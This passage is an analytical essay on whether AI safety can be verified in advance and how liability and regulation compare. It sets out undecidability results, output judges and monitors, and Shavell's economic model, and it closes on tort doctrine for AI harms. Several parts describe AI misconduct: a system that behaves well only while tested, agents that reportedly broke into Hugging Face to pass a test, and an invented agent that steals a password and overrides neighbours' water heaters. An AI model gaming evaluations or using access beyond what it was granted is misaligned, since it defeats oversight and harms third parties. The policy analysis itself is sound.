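This result is only mildly reassuring about AI, because AI systems are not random programs. Someone could deliberately build a system that behaves well until its tests are over, and a capable system might learn to do the same, so watching such a system during tests would not reliably show how it will behave later.

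### Rules that a computer can check

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem too widely. The theorem is about which output a program gives for each input. It does not apply to differences in speed, memory use or design between programs that give identical outputs. For example, some machines have ten states and others don't, but a computer can easily check this by counting. To use the theorem to show that nobody can check whether a machine is "moral" or "contained", one would first have to show that these words refer only to its outputs. Fox concludes that such checks are not necessarily impossible.

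The objection does not help an inspector who wants to know whether a program will ever do harm, because the HaltHarm proof shows, without using Rice's theorem, that no general procedure can answer that question. It is more useful to a regulator writing rules, who can require that a system contain no code for making payments or set a limit on its size. A computer can check both rules despite the undecidability theorems, though neither rule guarantees safety.

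Pérez-Acle shows that some rules about behavior can also be checked, because a finite record can establish that a program did something, though not that it never will. A rule that an agent must never make an improper payment is therefore hard to certify. If the rule is that the agent must register with an auditor before its first payment, a short log can prove that it complied, and the auditor doesn't need to predict what the agent will buy.

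### Building systems that come with guarantees

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem. They argue that because nobody can check an arbitrary AI system after it is built, engineers should start from parts with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. Engineers can build any number of systems this way, and all of them will have those properties.

Their simplest example is an ordinary neural network. It turns an input into an output through a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so it always finishes. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle an inspector could try them all. In practice there are far too many, since a prompt of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits, and 2^8000 has more than 2,400 digits.

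They therefore suggest filtering the outputs with a second program, the judge, which checks each one against the input before anyone receives it. If an output fails, the system replaces it with a harmless default, such as a refusal. The combined system always passes the check, even if nobody understands the network inside it. This is consistent with the undecidability of the halting problem because the engineer has changed the program instead of predicting what the original would do.

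The guarantee is weaker for agents. An agent runs a model repeatedly in a loop, and the loop may never end, even if each run does. Melo and colleagues would force the loop to stop after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that a system that always stops can still do harm, and that the main difficulty is defining the judge. A judge can easily check that a payment is below $500, but it can't determine from an email's text alone whether the recipient will lose their savings because of it.

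Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting systems to finite machines doesn't remove the problem. An inspector can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though in the worst case this takes far too long. No algorithm can certify a property for finite systems of every size. And if a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can always determine whether a safe version will become unsafe.

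A license for today's version of a system gives little assurance about a version that doesn't exist yet. The licensing authority could make the license lapse whenever the system changes, as it would for any new model. It would then have to either refuse systems that constantly rewrite themselves or approve limits within which they may do so.

### Finite systems and very long checks

Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem does not apply to them. A machine with *m* bits of memory has only 2^*m* possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat itself forever. An inspector could therefore find out whether it halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state. But 2^*m* is so large for any real computer that this method is impractical.

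More detailed results describe how hard it is to check particular kinds of network. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects several of them:

- Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is *NP-complete*. Every known method takes time that grows explosively with the size of the network in the worst case.
- For one class of transformers, the design behind language models, checking simple properties is *EXPSPACE-complete*. In the worst case it needs an amount of memory that grows exponentially.
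- Checking whether a system meets a given standard of behavior on every possible input is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem for simple networks, and undecidable for systems that can run any program.

Großmann says that these results concern the worst case and do not show that every system is hard to check. An inspector may be able to prove a narrow property of a small network quickly. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove a broad safety property of a large model. Großmann concludes that safety requires continual adjustment by institutions as well as engineers, which is not an argument for leaving AI to the courts.

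A deadline also makes the problem solvable, but not easy. If a regulator asks only whether a program will perform a forbidden operation within its first T steps, running it for T steps gives the answer. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is right about every program can be much faster than this, and his proof resembles Turing's. If a faster method existed, someone could write a program that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of the prediction before the deadline. Reading the code can therefore save much time only if the inspector sometimes makes mistakes or leaves a case undecided.

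*A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) shows that digital computers cannot provide certain guarantees of correctness for problems that involve continuous quantities, such as exact positions. Some legal requirements might therefore be impossible to meet. The obstacle disappears if the problem uses numbers rounded to a fixed number of digits, as computers do in practice, but no algorithm can always determine which rounded numbers faithfully represent the original problem. Legislators could avoid much of the difficulty by not requiring perfect correctness.

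### The formal case for waiting

So far, the theorems don't particularly favor liability. A better argument for it rests on the difference between confirming that a program does harm and confirming that it doesn't.

Suppose that people can recognize harm when it happens. We can then test a program by running it and checking after each step whether it has done harm. This test will eventually detect any harm the program does, but it may go on forever if the program never does any. Whether a program ever does harm is therefore a *semi-decidable* question, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

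No algorithm can do the same for safe programs. If one could confirm every safe program, an inspector could alternate between running a step of it and a step of the search for harm. One of the two would eventually succeed, and the inspector would know whether the program was harmful. The HaltHarm proof rules out any method that can do this for every program.

Pérez-Acle writes about gatekeepers, not courts, but his result suggests an argument for liability. A license might require proof that a system will never do harm, but no procedure can always supply that proof, even for safe systems. Liability only requires people to recognize harm after it has happened. A harmful system will eventually cause harm that people can see, and a safe system can stay on the market without proof that it is safe. On this view, a legislature should choose liability because it depends on harm that can be confirmed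 once it happens.

### Why waiting does not settle the matter

Even under liability, the developer has to decide how careful to be before any harm occurs. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. It would reduce the expected harm by $20 million, so a developer who expects to pay for the accident should take the precaution. But the developer can only work this out if it can roughly estimate both probabilities. If a regulator faces an undecidable question about whether the system will do harm, so does the developer.

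The developer could use a rough estimate instead of a proof, but the regulator could use the same estimate to require the precaution. If rough estimates are good enough, undecidability is no objection to rules set in advance, and if they aren't, the developer can't work out which precautions to take even under the threat of damages. Developers may know more about their systems than regulators do, and that could be a good reason to prefer liability, but the theorems apply equally to both.

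The formal argument also leaves out the damage done by the time a harmful program is detected. In the mathematics, an observer only records that the program has performed a forbidden operation, but in real life somebody has been injured by then. A court can order compensation but can't undo the injury. Waiting for harm to occur may be acceptable when the first accident is small and people can learn from it, but it is a poor method for a system whose first accident might kill thousands of people.

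Watching for harm doesn't require liability either. Before release, a regulator can run the system in a simulation, where a forbidden payment moves no real money. Simulations miss things, which is a reason to watch after release as well, but an agency that can withdraw a license can do that too. An operator can also add a monitor that blocks a forbidden operation when the system attempts it. *Intent-Driven Computing* objects that monitors observe effects after a program has acted, when the damage may already have happened. Großmann distinguishes monitors that check an action beforehand from those that review it later, and the objection applies only to those that review it later.

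If a program does harm, running it will eventually reveal the harm, but there is no limit on how long that can take. Alfonseca and colleagues mention *busy beavers*, tiny machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. One with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps. Another, with six, runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, which is far more than any computer could perform in the lifetime of the universe. If that machine did something harmful at the end, running it would eventually reveal the harm, but no victim or court would still exist.

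For the same reason, nobody needs to worry about that machine. Law is concerned with harm over years or decades, and the two questions no longer differ once there is a deadline. People who have watched a system for 30 years and can recognize harm will know whether it did any in that time, and they can confirm "no" as easily as "yes". On the day of release, they can't yet get either answer by watching. Liability therefore has a formal advantage only if there is no time limit.

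Finally, a court needs to know what caused the harm, not just that it occurred. In Pérez-Acle's model, the program's own record shows that it performed the forbidden operation, but he notes that such an operation is not a model of harm. Outside the model, if a patient dies after a hospital uses an AI system, the illness, the doctor or another program might be responsible. The patient's family will have to prove what caused the death, and observing the events may not be enough to prove it. Großmann adds that a system can cause harm by accident even when it follows its developer's intentions, and may depart from them without causing any.

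## How liability and regulation compare when risks are poorly known

The undecidability theorems limit developers and regulators equally, so they give no reason to trust one more than the other with decisions about safety. In practice, though, developers may know more than regulators. In the standard economic analysis, which Steven Shavell published in two 1984 articles about accidents, liability has an advantage when the people who create a risk know more about it than the government does. That advantage disappears if nobody knows much about the risk, which is the premise of the argument from unpredictability.

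### What the choice depends on

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations:

1. The people who create a risk may know more about it than the government does, or less. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to them, so it works better when they know more.
2. They may be unable to pay for all the harm they could do. The threat of a lawsuit then gives them too little reason to be careful, while a safety standard still applies to them.
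3. They may never face a lawsuit, for instance because the harm is spread over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace.
4. Courts have work to do only after someone gets hurt, while inspectors also have to check people who would never have hurt anyone. This usually makes liability cheaper to run.

Sarel applies the list to ChatGPT and finds that it mostly favors liability. Developers probably know more than regulators because the technology changes so fast. They are especially likely to know which precautions they could build into their own code and what these would cost. Regulation would be expensive to run, since developers can move their servers to a more lenient country and every government is tempted to leave regulating to the others.

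Regulation has an advantage when those responsible for harm might escape a lawsuit. In Sarel's example, a lawyer relies on false information from ChatGPT and harms a client. The client can sue the lawyer, but it isn't obvious that OpenAI owes the client anything. And if the system keeps learning, it may have stopped making the mistake by the time anyone sues, which would make the mistake hard to prove.

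Sarel says that whether a developer can pay for a harm depends on the size of the harm and the developer's wealth. The lawyer's client loses a moderate sum, which OpenAI could easily pay. But the people who want AI licensed are mostly worried about disasters, where a developer's inability to pay could outweigh all the other considerations. Sarel's overall count of three considerations to one in favor of liability is therefore not much help in deciding how to handle disasters.

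### Shavell's model

Shavell built a mathematical model that includes knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit. He circulated it as *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) and published it as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984).

In the model, each party can spend an amount x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. An accident does harm h, which differs from party to party. The social cost of one party's activity is the cost of its care plus the harm it can be expected to do:

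x + p(x)h

The combined cost of care and expected harm is lowest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. A party that could do more harm should therefore take more care.

Under liability, each party knows its own h but may not have to pay for all of it. Victims sue with probability q, and a party that loses can pay no more than its assets, y. It therefore chooses the level of care that minimizes

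x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the harm or the assets, whichever is smaller. If victims always sue and the party can always pay, this is the same as the social cost, and the party takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. A company with $1 billion is no more careful about a possible $50 billion accident than about a possible $1 billion accident, because it would lose $1 billion either way. (Shavell assumes strict liability here, but says that negligence would give essentially the same results.)

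A regulator can make every party take care, however poor it is and however unlikely a lawsuit. But the regulator in the model cannot see any party's h. It knows only how h varies across all of them, so it sets one standard, s, to minimize

s + p(s)E(h)

where E(h) is the average harm. This gives the right level of care for a party of average danger. Safer parties have to spend too much, and more dangerous ones can get away with spending too little.

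If a government could use only one of the two, regulation would be better where q (the chance that an injurer is sued) or y (the injurer's assets) is low enough, or where the parties are similar enough for one standard to suit them all. Liability would be better in other cases. Shavell finds that in a wide range of cases it is best to use both, so that parties must meet the standard and still pay for the harm they do. Liability alone is best if victims always sue and injurers can always pay. If q or y is very low, liability adds nothing to regulation, because it leads nobody to do more than the standard requires.

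The best standard is usually lower when liability is also in force. In Shavell's example, parties could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability requires each to spend $86.12 on care. If they have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70, and it affects only the safest parties because the others already spend more. If they have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to help, and the best standard is again $86.12.

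### A worked example

Suppose that developers release two kinds of AI system in equal numbers. An accident causes $100 million of harm with one kind and $10 billion with the other. Without precautions, each system has a 10% chance of an accident. Spending x million dollars on care lowers that chance to p(x) = 0.1e^(−x), so the first $1 million lowers it to 3.7% and the second to 1.4%. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how much knowledge is worth.

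The right amount of care, in millions of dollars, is the natural logarithm of 0.1h, where h is the harm an accident would cause, also in millions. For a system that could cause $100 million in harm, that is $2.30 million, which lowers the chance of an accident to 1%. For one that could cause $10 billion, it is $6.91 million, which lowers the chance to 0.01%. The remaining expected harm is $1 million in both cases.

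A regulator who can't tell the systems apart bases the standard on the average harm of $5.05 billion, so every developer has to spend $6.22 million. The table compares this with liability, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Care for a $100 million system | Care for a $10 billion system | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation alone | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7.22 |
| Liability alone, victims always sue, assets of 10,000 | 2.30 | 6.91 | 5.61 |
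| Liability alone, victims always sue, assets of 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 8.95 |
| Liability alone, 60% of victims sue, assets of 10,000 | 1.79 | 6.40 | 5.76 |
| Both, 60% of victims sue, assets of 10,000 | 2.30 | 6.40 | 5.68 |

If developers can pay in full and victims always sue, liability leads developers to take the right amount of care, and no rule could bring the average cost below $5.61 million per system. Regulation costs $1.62 million more per system. About nine tenths of that extra cost comes from the less dangerous systems, whose developers have to spend $6.22 million on care when $2.30 million would have been right. The rest comes from the dangerous systems, which have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a $10 billion accident when 1 in 10,000 would have been right.

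The comparison reverses if developers have only $1 billion in assets. Those with dangerous systems then spend $4.61 million on precautions, which leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $10 billion accident. The average cost rises to $8.95 million, and regulation is cheaper. In this example, regulation is better whenever developers' assets are below about $1.66 billion, a sixth of the harm the dangerous systems could do. Shavell returned to the problem of limited assets in a 1986 article, and it matters enough for AI to need its own discussion.

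Liability holds up much better when some victims don't sue. If 60% of victims sue, liability costs 5.76, still far less than regulation. Adding a standard of 2.30 lowers the cost to 5.68. The standard can be this low because it only has to correct the developers of less dangerous systems, while the threat of a lawsuit makes developers of more dangerous ones spend $6.40 million.

That is a small gain, but it grows as lawsuits become rarer. If only a quarter of victims sue, liability alone and regulation alone both cost about 7.22, and using both costs 6.41. (In 1990 Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson gave another reason for using both, which is that injurers may not know how much care a court will demand.)

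### If developers don't know the risk either

In the example so far, every developer has known which kind of system it has, but the regulator hasn't. This is *private knowledge*. Now suppose that developers, like the regulator, know only that half of all systems could do $100 million of harm and half could do $10 billion. This is *shared ignorance*, which people seem to have in mind when they say that nobody can predict what an AI system will do.

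A developer with enough assets to cover any accident now expects one to cost it $5.05 billion on average. The regulator used the same figure to set the standard, so the developer also spends $6.22 million on care, and the social cost is again $7.22 million. A developer with only $1 billion would lose either $100 million or $1 billion in an accident, an average of $550 million. It therefore spends only $4.01 million on care, and the social cost rises to $13.19 million.

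| Rule | Average social cost if developers know their own risk | Average social cost if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation alone | 7.22 | 7.22 |
| Liability alone, victims always sue, assets of 10,000 | 5.61 | 7.22 |
| Liability alone, 60% of victims sue, assets of 10,000 | 5.76 | 7.38 |
| Liability alone, victims always sue, assets of 1,000 | 8.95 | 13.19 |

Regulation costs the same in both columns because the regulator doesn't know which systems are dangerous in either case. Liability costs more in the second column because it relies on developers knowing which systems are dangerous, and in that column they don't.

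In Shavell's model, whatever the numbers, a developer who knows no more than the regulator can at best match the regulator's choice, and it will take less care if it might escape a lawsuit or run out of money. Liability therefore never does better than regulation at getting such developers to take the right precautions. It could still be the better choice overall because it costs less to administer, which the model leaves out. In his own example, Shavell estimates that accidents happen about 3 times in 10,000, so expected legal costs are well under a dollar per party, and inspecting each party for less would be hard. But the saving matters less for advanced AI, because only a few companies build the largest models and each could do a great deal of harm.

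Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that liability is especially promising when people are uncertain about the risk. Besides Weil's points that damages adjust to the harm and that companies can choose their own precautions, they stress that liability postpones the main decisions until everybody knows more.

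By the time of a trial, a court knows more than a regulator because it can see whether the system did $100 million of harm or $10 billion. This helps the court set damages, but it comes too late to help the developer decide how much to spend on care. The calculation for shared ignorance already assumes that courts measure harm perfectly, and liability still costs 7.22. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) says that any program to reduce AI risk has to rest, at least implicitly, on an estimate of the size of the risk.

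Weil and Arnold argue more convincingly that companies should choose their own precautions. Shavell assumes a regulator that doesn't know which systems are dangerous but does know how well precautions work and what they cost. Real regulators may not know those things either. A developer could know as little as the regulator about the size of a possible disaster and still know much better which safeguards would make one less likely. Liability would then keep some of its advantage. A regulator could get some of the same benefit by setting a maximum failure rate and letting developers decide how to meet it, if it could measure the failures.

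Tran's premise is more extreme than the shared ignorance in the example, because under Knightian uncertainty nobody knows even the probabilities. Neither the developer nor the regulator could then calculate an average harm, so both would have to guess. Tran's call for more attention to what happens after harm makes sense for compensation, since victims will need to be compensated whatever anyone predicted.

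Liability does less to make developers careful, though, when the unknown part of the risk is the size of the worst disasters. A developer with $1 billion would lose all of it whether a disaster cost $10 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to find out which is right, although the difference matters greatly to everyone else.

### If the regulator knows something that developers don't

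Shavell also considers the case in which the regulator and the parties each know something the other doesn't. He splits the harm into two parts, h = h₁ + h₂. Each party knows its own h₁, which depends on its circumstances, and only the regulator knows h₂, which is the same for everyone. Under liability, the parties have to guess h₂, and they take too little care if they guess too low. Regulation does better than liability if h₂ is much larger than the parties think. If h₂ is much smaller, liability alone is best, since the parties are already taking more care than they need to. In between, using both is best, with a standard that rises with h₂.

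A regulator's better knowledge of risk favors regulation only if the regulator can't share that knowledge with the parties. Shavell argues that some information about risk is too complex or technical to pass on. That may be true when a small business handles a toxic chemical, but AI companies employ plenty of people who could understand a regulator's findings, and Sarel sees no reason why the government would have trouble explaining them. One exception is secret information, such as what an intelligence agency knows about people trying to steal a model.

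Underestimating a risk can be far more expensive than being unsure about it. If all the developers in the example wrongly believe that their systems could do only $100 million of harm, each spends $2.30 million on care, and the dangerous half have a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. The average social cost is then $52.80 million, compared with $7.22 million under a regulator who knows that half the systems are dangerous.

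A regulator who made the developers' mistake would set the standard at $2.30 million and produce the same cost. The comparison therefore depends on who is more likely to underestimate the danger. Developers have better information, but they profit from releasing their systems and are under pressure to do it before their competitors. Regulators don't have those reasons for optimism, though companies may influence them. Sarel cites the legal scholars Michael Faure, Louis Visscher and Franziska Weber, who argue that politically powerful firms can weaken a regulator's desire to look for risks, and who take this as a reason to add liability to regulation.

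### Which case fits AI companies

Shavell thinks governments have, very roughly, used liability and regulation where each is appropriate. If someone chops down a tree and it hits the neighbor's garage, the courts deal with it. No agency could know much about that tree, everyone can see who did the damage, and most people can pay for a garage. Governments regulate nuclear plants and asbestos in advance because the losses can exceed everything a company owns and a cancer patient may never find out what caused the illness. They also regulate commonly known dangers, such as driving fast past a school. In many regulated areas, including aviation, victims can also sue.

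AI systems have features of both the tree and the nuclear plant. Their developers clearly know things that the government doesn't. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot find out for themselves which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do or how the company uses them. One provision it examines lets regulators request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but regulators first have to know that the provision covers that developer. Employees could report a problem to regulators, but only if they notice it, realize that it matters to regulators and are willing to risk their careers.

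Companies can also keep accidents to themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI did not report it, possibly in part because the scope of the EU's reporting requirement is unclear.

All this is private knowledge, which favors liability, but governments can reduce how much of it stays private. New York requires large developers to file disclosure statements before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model (one of the most advanced) in the state, and to renew them every two years. California's SB 53 requires such companies to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. The more regulators learn in these ways, the smaller the advantage of liability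 becomes. In the worked example, a regulator who could tell the two kinds of system apart would set a separate standard for each and bring the cost down to 5.61, even if the developers had no money to pay damages.

Developers know much less about how their systems will affect the world. A summary of an international scientific report, CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, mentions that developers keep important information to themselves, but also that pre-release tests do not always predict how a system behaves in real use. The Hugging Face break-in apparently surprised even OpenAI.

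In a 2024 article, Weil says both that government agencies are poorly placed to understand frontier AI compared with the companies that train it, and that "no one knows" how to build highly capable systems that people can count on to be safe. He adds that no set of rules short of banning systems above a certain level of capability would ensure safety.

These claims are compatible, because companies could know more than agencies and still know very little. But only the first is a reason to prefer liability. Making companies pay for harm will get them to act on what they know about which systems are dangerous. A company that doesn't know which ones are dangerous can't work out what to do from the prospect of a huge bill, except perhaps to stop or to try to find out.

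Developers seem to know more than regulators about ordinary failures. A developer has the logs of how people use its system, knows how often it has gone wrong and can compare the cost of different fixes. The harm is also often small enough for the developer to pay for. Developers and regulators are closer to equally ignorant about catastrophes, because there have been too few for anyone to learn from. The damage from a catastrophe could also easily exceed what the developer owns. So liability works best for ordinary failures, which worry people least. Weil and Arnold say that the case for liability is particularly strong for extreme risks, because there are no established good practices for a rule to require. That would be a good argument if the threat of damages gave developers enough reason to work out such practices.

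### Whether liability gets developers to learn

The shared-ignorance example assumed that nobody could reduce their ignorance, but real developers can run more tests. A strictly liable developer with enough assets to pay full damages expects costs of $7.22 million if it doesn't know which kind of system it has, and $5.61 million on average if it finds out first. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $1.62 million to find out, which is exactly what the knowledge is worth to society. Under a fixed standard, it would have to spend $6.22 million on care whatever it learned, so finding out would save it nothing.

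Liability for unknown risks can lead companies to do more research into them, a strength that the four-step argument doesn't mention. Faure, Visscher and Weber make this point about liability in general, and Sarel applies it to AI. Weil adds that strict liability rewards companies for inventing new safety measures, while regulators can mostly only demand measures that already exist. A rule could require a company to spend money on safety research, but it would be hard to check whether the company was really trying.

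A developer gains much less from knowing which kind of system it has when it can't pay for all the harm. With $1 billion in assets, it would save only about $0.55 million on average, though society would save $4.24 million. If the tests cost $2 million, the developer would not run them unless a regulator required it, even though they would save society more than twice that.

A negligence rule can even discourage companies from learning about risks, if courts judge them only by what they knew at the time. Sarel gives the example of a developer who doesn't buy a tool for detecting bugs, so that nobody can later fault the developer for leaving those bugs unrepaired. Courts can avoid this by asking what the company would have known if it had investigated properly, but they then have to decide how much investigation was reasonable.

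The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) takes the worry further in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calling tort liability "actively perverse" in certain important respects. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to have the power to investigate AI systems and reduce their risks before harm occurs. Weil's 2024 article was a reply to an earlier piece by Ramakrishnan and two colleagues that gave tort law an important but secondary role.

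Some precautions work even when the risks are poorly known. Sarel points out that better cybersecurity would protect an AI company against many kinds of attack, even if nobody could say which attack was coming or how much damage it would do. A developer might pay for such security because it fears lawsuits, but a regulator could require it just as easily, since the regulator wouldn't need to predict the attack either.

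### Whether to release the system at all

Another advantage of strict liability is that it makes people consider whether an activity is worth its risks, not only how carefully to do it, as Weil's example of the SUV driver illustrated. Courts leave this question out of negligence cases, possibly because they would find it hard to work out how much of an activity is right, as Shavell suggests in *Liability for Accidents* (2005).

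For an AI developer, the comparable decision is whether to release a system. Suppose a $10 billion system in the worked example would earn its developer $7.5 million before the cost of care. The right amount of care costs $6.91 million and leaves $1 million of expected harm, so the system costs society $7.91 million. That is more than it earns, so the developer shouldn't release it if nobody else benefits. Under negligence, the developer would release it anyway, because it pays only for the care. Strict liability would make it pay for the harm as well, so it would lose money by releasing the system and wouldn't do so.

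Most safety standards have the same weakness as negligence, because they govern how people do something and not whether they do it. Licensing is an exception, since the authority can refuse a license. But to refuse for the right reasons, it has to estimate both the benefits of the system and the cost of making it safe. Under strict liability, courts only have to measure the harm, and the developer can weigh the benefits and safety costs using its own figures.

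Critics worry that liability will make developers too cautious. In the worst case Sarel describes, companies are so afraid of paying for unknown risks that they stop innovating. Weil replies that strict liability only discourages projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that if a project would benefit people who don't pay for it, the government can subsidize it. This is right if developers estimate their risks well. If they overestimate the risks, strict liability will stop some good projects, and if they underestimate them, it will let through some terrible ones.

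Liability also does little to stop a company that can't pay damages from releasing a dangerous system. In the example, a developer with $1 billion in assets has a system that could cause $10 billion in harm, but it expects to pay only $5.6 million for care and damages combined. It would profit from releasing the system for $7.5 million, although the expected cost to society would be $14.6 million.

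## Why courts also need harm to be foreseeable

Whether a developer should pay for harm caused by an AI system often depends on *foreseeability*, the legal test of whether a reasonable person could have anticipated that kind of harm. If nobody could have, the victim may lose, even though the judge can now see what the system did. This is a problem for the argument from unpredictability, which relies partly on the claim that liability needs no prediction because courts look back at harm that has already happened.

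### An invented fire

Suppose the owner of an office building tells an AI agent to cut the electricity bill. The local power company pays customers to use less power when the grid is under strain, and the agent works out that the building would earn more if that happened more often. It finds a repairman's password in the building's email, logs in to the service that controls the water heaters in 400 nearby homes, and switches all the heaters on at once. Then it turns down the office air conditioning and collects $300. An old transformer overheats and catches fire. The fire spreads to the bakery next door, burns the baker, Elena, and destroys her apartment upstairs.

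Nobody has seen an AI system start a fire this way, and the developer never tested for it. Elena has no contract with the developer, but she wants it to pay. Under American law she could argue that the developer was careless or that the agent was a defective product. She could also argue that the developer is liable for the agent's actions as an employer is for an employee's, or that releasing such agents is so dangerous that the developer must pay no matter how careful it was.

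### Negligence

To win a negligence case, Elena has to prove four things besides her injuries:

1. The developer had a duty to take care not to harm people like her.
2. It breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would have.
3. The lack of care caused the fire.
4. The fire was a foreseeable kind of result of that carelessness.

Rane explains in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that foreseeability traditionally belongs with causation, but that courts also use it to decide whether a duty exists. In 1976, for example, California's highest court held that therapists could owe a duty to a woman their patient had threatened to kill, partly because her murder was so foreseeable. Elena should have no trouble establishing a duty, because people generally have to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical injury.

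She has to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the exact course of events. In a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, workmen had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one into the hole and was burned in an explosion that nobody could have expected. He won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play with them. But in a case that the Privy Council in London decided in 1961, a ship had spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The shipping company didn't have to pay for the fire because it could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

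Elena's case therefore depends on how the court describes what happened. Nobody could have foreseen it if the court describes it as a fire from water heaters that an AI agent switched on to earn a rebate. But if the court describes it as damage by an agent that breaks into other people's systems to do its job, a developer could easily have foreseen it, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test. The developer would answer that it could have foreseen stolen data, but not a fire at a bakery.

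Courts have no formula for choosing between such descriptions. Rane discusses the legal realists, scholars who suspect that judges first decide who deserves to pay and then call the harm foreseeable or not. Psychological experiments give this suspicion some support, finding for instance that people rate the same outcome as more foreseeable when the victim is a child or a disabled person. To estimate what it might owe, a developer therefore has to predict both what the agent will do and whether a court will call the resulting harm foreseeable.

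Breach is harder to prove. Like the victims in Weil's example of the fraudulent agent, Elena may be unable to name a precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that the developer could have chosen not to release the system. Courts already reason this way about other products. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, a judge said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without a substantial risk, it "should not be played there at all".

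Ramakrishnan says he has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him to do so. The company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer who told a jury it couldn't make a dangerous model any safer would invite punitive damages. California has barred defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

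This reply is convincing if the developer knew, or should have known, that the risk was substantial. But the woman in the cricket case lost because balls were so rarely hit out of the ground that the risk of hitting someone was very small. A jury can't decide whether taking a risk was careless without knowing roughly how large it looked before the accident. Elena will therefore struggle to prove breach if nobody could have estimated the risk of the agent's behavior. If a reasonable developer could have estimated it, a regulator with the same information could have too, and could have written a rule.

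Elena also has to connect the carelessness to the fire. If she discovers that the developer skipped a week of safety tests, the developer can reply that another week wouldn't have revealed a trick nobody had thought of. Weil sees this as a further reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the burden of proof when it would defeat a whole class of deserving victims. If a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. A federal appeals court went further in a 1998 case, holding that if an act is careless because it makes a particular type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

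That inference would help Elena if the skipped tests were meant to catch break-ins, but not if nobody knew what type of accident the tests should have checked for.

### Losses without physical damage

Elena would have a much weaker claim if the transformer had only failed and left her bakery without power for a week. Courts generally impose no duty to protect strangers from purely financial losses, even foreseeable ones, and they impose a duty to avoid emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls the result a *remedial black hole*. If a careless developer releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that traumatizes a child with sexual messages, the victim may recover nothing under existing negligence law.

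He illustrates the problem with a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying clever things about the market. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's advice can't sue the trader, and existing rules shield the developer of an AI agent that commits fraud in much the same way.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a new duty for developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He favors this partly because many developers have promised governments to guard against such behavior, and partly because developers made the agents, which puts them closer to the wrongdoing than an employer who merely hired a dishonest person. In 2023, New York's highest court allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for poorly supervising an employee, stressing that the bank knew or should have known that he was likely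 to commit fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks developers can readily foresee fraud by their agents too, because tests have already shown models behaving deceptively. His proposal would thus fill the gap in the law by relying on misconduct that developers can predict.

### Turning surprise into evidence

Another proposal, which Ramakrishnan calls a *behavioral malfunction doctrine*, would let Elena use the agent's strange behavior as evidence. It extends *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone has been careless. If a model clearly malfunctions, the victim could take the case to a jury without expert witnesses or any other proof of what the developer did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

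A court would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests three possible tests: whether the behavior would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, whether it violated clear expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions. Elena's agent used a stolen password to get into other people's accounts, which would probably count as a malfunction under all three.

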